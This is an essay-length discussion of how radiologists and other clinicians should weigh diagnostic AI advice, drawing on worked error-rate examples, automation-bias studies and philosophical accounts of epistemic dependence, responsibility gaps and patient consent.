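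This dispute is partly about words, since many writers use "trust" to mean justified confidence in a result. But reliance and trust call for different evidence. A hospital can measure a classifier's reliability by comparing its answers with biopsies. That comparison would not show whether the vendor would warn the hospital about a fault. The patient usually can't check the classifier or the vendor, and has to trust the radiologist and the hospital.

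### A better reader that is usually wrong in this disagreement

The radiologist should not necessarily defer to the classifier just because it is more accurate than she is. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose 10,000 people have scans and 100 of them have a tumour. The radiologist finds 80 of the tumours and raises false alarms about 200 healthy people. The classifier is better on both counts, finding 90 tumours and raising 99 false alarms. The radiologist calls 9,720 scans normal, including 20 with tumours she missed. Suppose the classifier flags 12 of those 20, along with 97 (1%) of the 9,700 healthy scans. Of its 109 flags on scans she called normal, only 12 (11%) are correct.

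The system, though the better reader, is therefore wrong in about eight out of nine disagreements of this kind, because tumours are rare and the expert's own reading is good evidence that a scan is healthy. But its flag raises the chance of a tumour from 0.2% to 11%. She should take another look before sending the patient home, even though the patient probably does not have a tumour.

The figure would be higher if the disease were more common or the classifier raised fewer false alarms. She needs to know how often the classifier is right when it flags something she did not see, and overall accuracy does not measure that.

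### Depending on experts one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe things they cannot check. A layperson may have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, even if she cannot assess them herself. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

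If this is right, the radiologist cannot dismiss the flag just because she can't follow the classifier's calculations. According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi go further, arguing that because human expertise is largely untraceable too, professionals should learn to work with opaque systems instead of trying to see inside them. The paper accepts their premise about human expertise but rejects their conclusion for clinical diagnosis, partly because a doctor can question a colleague and hold him accountable.

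Hardwig's argument applies only if the layperson has good reason to think the expert is competent. A human expert's training and reputation supply some of that reason. A classifier has neither, so the radiologist needs another kind of evidence that it is competent.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor may believe a classifier's result without understanding how the classifier works, if there is good evidence that it is reliable. Their argument is based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. This view is called computational reliabilism when the process runs on a computer. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of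 experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone cannot establish that a system is reliable. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap to show the radiologist which parts of the scan influenced the classifier. The radiologist now needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent, because they say their account does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The first claim fits the rest of their argument better.

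A harder problem is deciding which record of reliability counts. In the worked example, the classifier is right about 98.9% of all scans, but only 11% of the time when it flags a scan the radiologist thought was normal. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others. Reliabilism can help the radiologist only if someone has followed up the scans on which she and the classifier disagreed, because overall accuracy doesn't show how often the classifier is right in those cases.

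Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors may both believe the algorithm and still act differently, each for the sake of safety. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. An action can also be justified without the belief. In the tumour example, an 11% chance is too low for belief but high enough for another scan.

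Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Other critics doubted that evidence of reliability could replace transparency, and Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists this among the most common worries.

### Disagreeing with something that gives no reasons

When two equally competent doctors disagree, they can compare their reasons, and one of them may discover a mistake. Philosophers call this peer disagreement. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, ask what happens when one of the peers is an algorithm. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) quotes their central question of how much weight the clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis. If the algorithm is opaque and she is as confident as it appears to be,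 she cannot settle the disagreement by discussion, because she has no reasons from the algorithm to compare with her own.

Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens among those who favour deference, citing their remark that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the algorithm probably learned from several experts. But they also report that Grote and Berens stress how hard it is to weigh an output without knowing how the algorithm reached it.

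Their objection shows that the radiologist cannot argue with the classifier, but she may still find out who is right. If the classifier marks a spot, she can zoom in on it and compare it with a previous scan, as the chest radiologists in an earlier study did. She can also order a different kind of image or a biopsy. The objection is stronger when there is nothing more to inspect, as with the tool that estimated children's bone age from a single X-ray, or when the decision cannot wait.

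Another option is to combine the two judgements with a formula. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "peer model" that adds together the probabilities the clinician and the algorithm each assign to the possible diagnoses, then rescales the totals. When the two opinions have equal weight, this is the same as averaging them. If the radiologist puts the chance of a tumour at 1% and the classifier puts it at 70%, the result is 35.5%, whereas the true figure in the worked example was 11%. Averaging is quick and looks fair to both sides, but it ignores what happened in earlier disagreements.

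Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a different rule, the "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give a second opinion if the system contradicts the first. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with the classifier. The rule suits the tumour case well. It would require 309 extra readings for every 10,000 scans. Only the classifier flagged 109 of these scans, and rereading them might catch up to 12 tumours that the radiologist missed. Only the radiologist flagged the other 200, of which 198 were false alarms. The rule would catch fewer tumours if the second radiologist tended to overlook the same ones as the first, which is likely when both have had similar training.

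The rule doesn't catch the other 8 tumours, which both the radiologist and the classifier missed. Pozzi and colleagues object to the assumption that agreement is safe. They report that Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) use the term "false confirmation" for cases where the doctor becomes more confident because the system agrees with her, although both are wrong. This is the same danger as double-counting shared evidence. Checking a random sample of agreements would at least show how often false confirmation happens.

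A second opinion also takes time. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this with a 75-year-old who has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary but well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Treatment for such a clot works only if given promptly, and a second doctor might propose a third option.

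### Can a classifier be an authority?

As Pozzi and colleagues describe it, Bjerring and Busch (2021) take the strongest position in favour of deference. They argue that a doctor's obligations as a knower require her to bring her verdict into line with that of a superior AI system. They see this as a threat to patient-centred medicine, because she may then be unable to give the patient reasons for her verdict. They allow that her unspoken know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, but she must justify departing from it.

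Deferring to a system treats it as an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose word people should accept on a subject. Pozzi and colleagues quote a demanding definition by Keren (2007), under which an authority's statement gives the listener a reason to believe it and a reason to disregard her other evidence on the question. A patient who cannot read a scan may be wise to treat a radiologist this way.

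One dispute is whether an AI system can be an authority at all. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, say it can't, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person who has properly integrated a system into her own work can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. Hauswald (2025), in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, challenges the idea that an authority must have beliefs and intend to pass them on, a requirement that would rule out AI systems.

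The other dispute is whether the listener should disregard her own evidence, and the radiologist can decide this without settling the first. If she set aside her own reading and believed every flag, she would be wrong about 97 of the 109 patients. Her reading contains information that the classifier's answer does not replace. Disregarding it would make sense only if the classifier already had everything she knew and used it at least as well. The classifier can be better than she is without meeting that condition. Full deference is more plausible for a novice, who has less to add.

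Pozzi and colleagues would ask what the disagreement is about instead of looking for an authority. The doctor and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or assume different values. In the blood clot case, both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against a larger clot and the other against bleeding. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, taking account of the system's advice without following it.

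Compromise fits treatment decisions better than the tumour case, where the patient either has a tumour or doesn't. Even in treatment, a compromise is not always safer, because it can carry some of each option's risk without the full benefit of either. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for all disagreements. That seems right across medicine, but it leaves a busy radiologist with little guidance. A hospital can probably give more guidance for a single task, such as reading chest scans.

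### A team's record as evidence

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) focus on the team rather than the classifier. They ask when someone outside the team, such as a patient or a regulator, may accept a conclusion the radiologist and the classifier reach together. Extending computational reliabilism, they answer that outsiders may accept it if the way the two work together is a reliable process for the task. A record of complementarity is evidence of this because it suggests that either member alone would have been less reliable.

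A record of the team doing better than either the expert or the system alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No team could beat a classifier that never made a mistake, yet a radiologist who simply accepted its answers would be reliable. Two poor readers can do better together than apart and still miss most tumours. A good average can also hide worse results for one group of patients, and a software update may make the record out of date. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want evidence such as tests on the intended patients, user training and monitoring after the system goes into use.

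They also count the cost of teamwork. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool usually agree about whose voice is on a recording. Combining their judgements improves accuracy slightly, but every extra step uses her time, delays cases and has to survive cross-examination. The arrangement can be reliable even though the gain from teamwork is small. They define the net gain as:

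net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is the amount by which the team's loss falls below that of its better member, c measures the resources that working together takes, and λ is the improvement the institution requires per unit of c. In the tumour example, 109 second looks of five minutes each would take about nine hours. A hospital has to decide whether nine hours is worth spending for up to 12 tumours, and Ferrario and colleagues would have it report and justify the λ it used.

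A record of past cases can show the hospital which procedure has worked, although, as they acknowledge, it cannot show whether the radiologist or the system is right about today's scan. The record might, for example, support a rule that she re-examines every flagged scan but needs some further sign before she orders a biopsy. She would then not have to decide each time how far to defer. Of the positions so far, this gives the most usable answer to the tumour case, provided that someone has kept the record.

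### What experts do when the advice is wrong

These arguments assume that the radiologist can keep her own judgement separate from the classifier's while she weighs them. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this is difficult. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

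| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. A hospital could easily overlook this bias, because its junior and senior staff would perform alike as long as the system was working well.

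The experiment may exaggerate the problem. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the run of correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to rely on it. A real tool's errors may also look different from planted ones. But a tool that is rarely wrong could make people less watchful, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

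Language models can produce a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 85% on average, and the others scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups were free to ignore the advice and use their ordinary reference sources.

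The study shows that general training in AI is not enough to protect doctors from confident errors. Its sample is small, and because it compared good advice with partly bad advice, it does not show that the doctors would have done better with no advice.

A language model, unlike a classifier, can give reasons for its answer, but this may not solve the problem that Grote and Berens raised, because the model may also be able to give good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading people to give money differs from persuading a radiologist about a scan, so the result may not fully carry over.

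An expert has reason to give little weight to how convincing a system's answer sounds. Suppose a model produces a convincing argument for 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones. If a radiologist thought an answer had an even chance of being right, a convincing argument should raise that only to about 53%. A claim she can check, such as the location of a spot or a change since the last scan, is far more useful to her than a well-written explanation.

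### Good advice that experts turn down

Experts also reject correct advice. In five of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong usually rejected the AI's correct one. The mammography experiment showed the opposite tendency, perhaps partly because of when the AI's advice appeared. Doctors in the seven studies gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The mammography readers saw the AI's suggestion while forming their opinion.

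If so, asking doctors to answer first would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Urging them to trust AI more, or less, has the same drawback. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, which neither a general attitude toward AI nor a fixed order of answering provides.

Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and a patient suffers, investigators can find the recommendation, but if she dismisses a correct one, the harm may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues say that researchers have largely neglected cases in which someone overruled a correct medical AI and harmed a patient. They illustrate the danger with a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They also complain that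 official guidelines insist that doctors must be able to overrule AI but don't say when they should.

### What clinicians say about trust

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For a stable patient, 75% said they would trust AI, compared with 47% for a patient who was getting worse and 44% for one who was critically ill. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, while 79% thought that over-reliance on it puts patients at risk.

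The answers seem to reflect the stakes more than any evidence about accuracy, since nothing in the survey indicated that AI performs worse with sicker patients. It can be sensible to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, even if the system is equally reliable in both cases. But this caution could also lead clinicians to reject good advice when they have the least time to work out the answer themselves.

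In follow-up interviews with 11 of the clinicians, one emergency doctor described his approach as "trust, but verify". His ideal AI would "reinforce what I already thought, or help me think in a new way". An AI that reinforces what he already thought could give him false confirmation. Five of the clinicians also worked through a case of septic shock. They had little interest in AI for simple steps that follow a protocol, but were more open to it for complicated ones, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Yet trust in the survey was lowest for the sickest patients, so clinicians may most want AI's help with the decisions where they are least willing to depend on it.

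Eight of the 11 participants preferred an alert that did not mention AI. The alerts differed in other ways too, so the mention of AI may not have been the reason. If hospitals removed the AI label, clinicians might follow the advice more readily, but they would lose a clue to what information it could have been based on. The study used mock alerts and imagined patients, so it recorded opinions rather than behaviour. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of a similar system.

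For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a system, then in development, for judging risk to a baby during labour. The clinicians wanted accurate and quick warnings, and many wanted the system to consider the mother's other risk factors as well as the baby's heartbeat. Many also thought that final responsibility should remain theirs, and one obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" The clinicians regarded themselves as the authorities in the delivery room and wanted to judge the system's reliability on their own terms.

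## Who answers for a decision that no one on the team fully understood?

If an obstetrician can't defend her decision in court by pointing to what the computer said, she has to give another reason for it. She may not have one if she acted on a warning and nobody in the delivery room knew what triggered it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when such a decision goes wrong, and the law on who should pay damages is still changing.

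Two mistakes that could occur in the earlier invented example of 10,000 scans can help test the competing answers. In the *dropped suspicion*, the doctor sees a worrying spot, but the classifier rates the scan as normal, so she drops it. In the *dismissed flag*, the classifier flags a tumour, but she sees nothing and sends the patient home. Both patients have cancer. She followed bad advice in the first case and overrode good advice in the second, but neither choice was foolish, because dropping such a suspicion is a mistake only 1% of the time and dismissing such a flag is a mistake 11% of the time.

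### Knowledge and control

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had control over her action and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias says she must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives.

Knowledge asymmetry makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. The radiologist who drops her suspicion may not know that the classifier tends to miss tumours of this kind, and she can't find out by looking at the scan. Her ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have known better. Her excuse is strong if nobody had ever checked the classifier for this problem, but weak if the hospital had circulated a warning that she did not read.

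A radiologist can always reject the classifier's answer, but if she cannot tell good advice from bad, that choice gives her little control over whether the decision is right. With only three minutes for each patient, she has even less. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a 2022 paper on moral responsibility in human-AI military teams, lists awareness of the situation among the conditions of responsibility. It points out that operators have to oversee the AI and bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with it, although their awareness depends on how much they can see of the system's workings.

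The radiologist looks much more blameworthy for dismissing the classifier's correct flag than for dropping her own suspicion when the classifier was also wrong. Yet when she dismissed the flag, she knew no more about why the classifier had raised it than she would have if it had been false.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, and society bears the cost.

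A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement because no manual can specify what it will do after it has learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Neural networks are also opaque, which hides what the system has failed to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to take responsibility for them. Society must then either give up the machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

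Another of Matthias's examples, closer to medical teamwork, is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. An expert cannot check every diagnosis either, because the program exists for places without one. Even in a hospital that employs radiologists, experts who cannot verify an answer, like the radiologists with the bone-age tool, may be responsible for it in name only.

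The argument is weaker for many medical tools than for the lift. If a tool's version is fixed, a hospital can test it before relying on it. The developer of the classifier cannot predict which tumours it will miss, but testing can show that it misses about 10 in every 100. Whoever decided that this rate was acceptable had the knowledge and control needed to answer for that decision. Matthias similarly allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

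### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several problems. "Responsibility" can mean deserving blame, but also owing someone an explanation or having a duty to prevent harm, so the paper distinguishes four gaps.

| Gap | What goes missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame, because nobody could predict or prevent the harm | An avoidable crash involving an automated car |
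| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain the reasons for her diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

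Even a simple system that does not learn can open these gaps in responsibility. Large organisations already had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no individual seems responsible for it. The Dutch police managers who could not tell whether a recommendation came from the model or from an intelligence officer had trouble with public accountability, although the model was a fairly simple regression. The original Epic sepsis model may illustrate the gap in active responsibility, because hospitals had the records that would have shown how often it failed, but someone had to see checking them as part of their job.

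The distinction matters in the radiologist's case because closing one gap can leave another open. If the hospital accepts all the blame for the dropped suspicion and compensates the patient, he may still want to know why the radiologist and the classifier both missed his tumour, and nobody may be able to tell him. Conversely, even an excellent explanation of the classifier's error would not establish who was at fault.

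Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give reasons to care about culpability in particular. If designers and users can routinely avoid blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. People may also look for a scapegoat.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the operator often becomes the scapegoat when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral* crumple zone, a person with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

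Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out of the core. The operators thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off, and more than a third of the core melted.

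They had, in effect, dismissed a correct flag. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Nothing in the room showed that other valves had been wrongly left closed after a test two days earlier. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that the workers were trying to clear. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, though it also criticised the management and the design of the controls.

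Elish found the same pattern after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. She also warned of it in the case of the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

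These few famous accidents were chosen to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take more than their share of the blame. An operator who serves as a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that focusing on them hides the people who decided what the operators could see.

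Her idea is compatible with Matthias's worry that there may be nobody whom others can fairly blame, since she observes that people will blame somebody anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers a psychological reason for this. It hypothesizes that after a harmful mistake with no clear culprit, people take more responsibility if their teammate was an AI than if it was another person. Two human colleagues look equally capable of having caused the harm, whereas people tend to see an AI as carrying out instructions and the human as in charge.

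### Tracing responsibility back to those who chose the system

A natural reply to Matthias is that people designed the classifier, bought it, and decided how the radiologist should use it. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that only humans can be moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. They analyse human responsibility for these systems in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, which roughly means taking the care that one's position requires.

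Tracing responsibility for the dropped suspicion starts with what the developer and the hospital could have found out. If the developer knew that the classifier missed small tumours and didn't disclose it, the developer bears much of the blame. If the hospital never compared the classifier's answers with biopsies, it exposed patients to an error rate that it could have measured. Responsibility for the dismissed flag extends beyond the radiologist, the obvious suspect, to the manager who gave her three minutes per scan and to whoever set a threshold at which 97 of the 109 flags she would question were false alarms. A manager can foresee that staff who see so many false alarms will dismiss some real ones.

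Tracing responsibility works when someone skipped a step they should have taken. Even if the developer disclosed the test results, the hospital checked them on its own patients, and the radiologist took a second look, both the classifier and the radiologist will still miss some tumours. Tracing then leads to a group of people who made a reasonable decision that harmed a few patients and probably helped many more.

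### Taking responsibility as part of the job

Another reply is that professionals can take responsibility even where they are not to blame, which philosophers call "responsibilisation". Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose a shared version, in which the people involved with an opaque medical system voluntarily accept responsibility for its results. *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a version in which doctors may assume this responsibility by virtue of their profession.

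Asking only the doctor to accept responsibility is dangerous. A radiologist who volunteers to take the blame for an error that she could neither foresee nor prevent shields the vendor and the hospital from their share of it. Sharing responsibility reduces this danger if the vendor and the hospital each accept a part that corresponds to their influence.

*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) avoids the problem by separating responsibility from blame. Kiener starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer in which he acknowledges his part in the accident, explains what he did to prevent it, and assures them that he took the child's safety seriously.

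Kiener argues that a person who caused a harm is answerable for it if she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. This is because an obligation does not vanish when someone fails to achieve its aim. A parent who promised to take the children to the beach today but could not should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, someone who could not prevent a harm should do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

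By this test, the radiologist is answerable for both mistakes, and so are the engineers who built the classifier, the people who tested it, and the managers who brought it in. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. For example, if ten people each owe the patient a partial answer, any of them can refer him to the others.

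Kiener does not claim that his argument is conclusive, and he accepts that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility. His account also leaves Matthias's original question partly open, because Matthias asked who could justly take the blame or pay, and answerability settles neither. But it shows that someone can have to answer for a harm even when nobody is to blame. It also fits medicine well, since doctors already apologise to patients for harms that were nobody's fault.

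### Living with some blameless harm

Some philosophers accept that there is a responsibility gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view that Simpson and Müller proposed in 2016. When a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is culpable. According to Simpson and Müller, society can accept the same for AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

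Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that this answer comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for AI. The objection is stronger for a new kind of system than for a classifier that reads one kind of scan, because a hospital can compare that classifier's error rate with its radiologists' error rate.

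In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who make them carry a heavy burden. Delegating such a decision to a machine could lift that burden. The argument might apply to choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. It hardly applies to the two radiology mistakes, where there was a right answer and the patients wanted someone to find it.

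None of these replies handles both mistakes on its own. Tracing finds the people who should have known more. Kiener's account covers cases in which everyone was careful, but it supplies an answer without anyone to blame. This leaves Matthias's gap with a fairly small class of harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and medicine had plenty of those before AI. The risk Elish describes is probably more serious. The radiologist's decision is easy to find in the records, but a decision another company made years earlier about a threshold or a training set is not.

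### What professionals and patients say

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies of medical teams, 27 of which discussed accountability. According to 13 of these, the clinician remains responsible, sometimes because current systems are not reliable or explainable enough for any other arrangement. Two noted that influence over decisions is spreading to vendors, developers and workflow designers. For example, a tool that sorts cases by urgency affects what the doctor looks at before she has made any decision. Strong and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and control.

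The thirteen papers show what researchers commonly assume, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the arrangement works. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discuss accountability but rarely evaluate it. They warn that making the clinician responsible by default does not by itself prevent the predictable errors people make when working with AI.

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one National Health Service trust in the English Midlands. Twenty-eight thought that clinicians should be responsible for what happens to patients, and 23 wanted the AI's developers or the institution to share that responsibility. At least 11 must have held both views, which can both be true because a doctor can have the main responsibility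 without having all of it.

The doctors described the crumple zone without using the term. One, who signs the treatment orders, asked, if the AI's advice is wrong, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Another worried that if a chest X-ray tool led to unnecessary invasive tests, patients would blame the doctor rather than the system. A developer wondered whether wrongly prioritising a patient would count as a user error or an algorithmic fault, and wanted an agreed procedure for such incidents. One administrator's team already logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it. But staff complained that the AI's logs do not feed into the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents, so an investigator could easily reconstruct what the doctor did but miss what the system had recommended.

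Patients seem to want a person to answer for decisions made with AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients at a Belgian university hospital, then interviewed 16 patients and 11 doctors in depth. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient said. Most of the surveyed patients thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own, and another 45% were unsure. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half rated accountability as a high concern.

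The patients were also more willing to accept an error by a doctor than one by an AI. If the AI makes fewer errors, this preference could lead to avoidable deaths. It may partly reflect a wish for somebody who can explain the error and apologize, which a classifier can't do. The doctors agreed that responsibility stays with them, but said they have no control over how the systems work. One radiologist said it would be better if the developers took responsibility, because the software wasn't worth the money if doctors had to supervise everything.

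Both interview studies are small and local, and the Belgian survey described an imaginary tool. These studies are good evidence of which worries exist, but not of how common those worries are.

### Can a patient consent to advice that the doctor cannot explain?

One doctor in the English study, who could not see the logic behind an alert, asked, "how do I explain that to my patient?" This gap in moral accountability also raises a problem about consent. A patient who agrees to a biopsy should know why the doctor recommends it, but the doctor may know only that the classifier flagged something.

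Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without fully knowing how they work. Patients can still consent, because consent mainly concerns the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant. A patient can weigh such a risk without knowing how a drug or a neural network works.

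The radiologist in the worked example could therefore say something like, "I see nothing wrong, but the software has flagged your scan. About one in nine flags of this kind turns out to be cancer, so I'd like to do another scan." This gives the patient a reason for the second scan, which they can accept or reject, but it doesn't explain why the classifier flagged this particular patient. Kiener makes the related point that being answerable does not require a detailed report of what happened.

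A patient still loses something when nobody can fully explain the advice. The one-in-nine figure may be wrong for his group. A biomedical scientist in the English study said that colleagues had found that a system missed certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups, and that they then had to double-check everything. The recommendation may also contain a judgement about values, as in the blood clot case. If the doctor cannot tell which danger the system gave more weight, the patient cannot disagree with that weighting. So a patient can give valid consent to advice that nobody can fully explain, but only if the doctor knows how reliable it is for people like him and can explain the choice in terms of his own aims. With an untested system she can do neither, and she should not present its output as a reason.

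Whether she must mention the AI at all is a separate question. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science* (Brereton, Malik and colleagues, 2023) lists it as unsettled, and reports that patients often do not learn whether the final decision followed the AI's recommendation or went against it. In the Belgian survey, 12 of the 51 patients did not know whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis.

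The patients there disagreed about how much disclosure matters. One said he does not ask a plumber which tool he uses. Another wanted to know when the doctor's opinion "has also been influenced by artificial intelligence". Some doctors thought disclosure respected the patient's autonomy, while others feared it would confuse patients or make them worry about false alarms the doctor had already ruled out. A sensible rule might depend on whether the AI changed the recommendation. The plumber comparison is fair if the doctor would have ordered the same biopsy anyway, but if she ordered it only because the AI flagged something, not mentioning the flag leaves out her reason. Texas has a broader rule, which since September 2025 has required doctors who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

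European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, mainly those that a computer makes alone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a human make the final decision does not always remove the right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a phone company refused a woman a contract, the court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A radiologist who really weighs the classifier's answer against her own reading probably falls outside these rulings, but one who accepts every answer might not.

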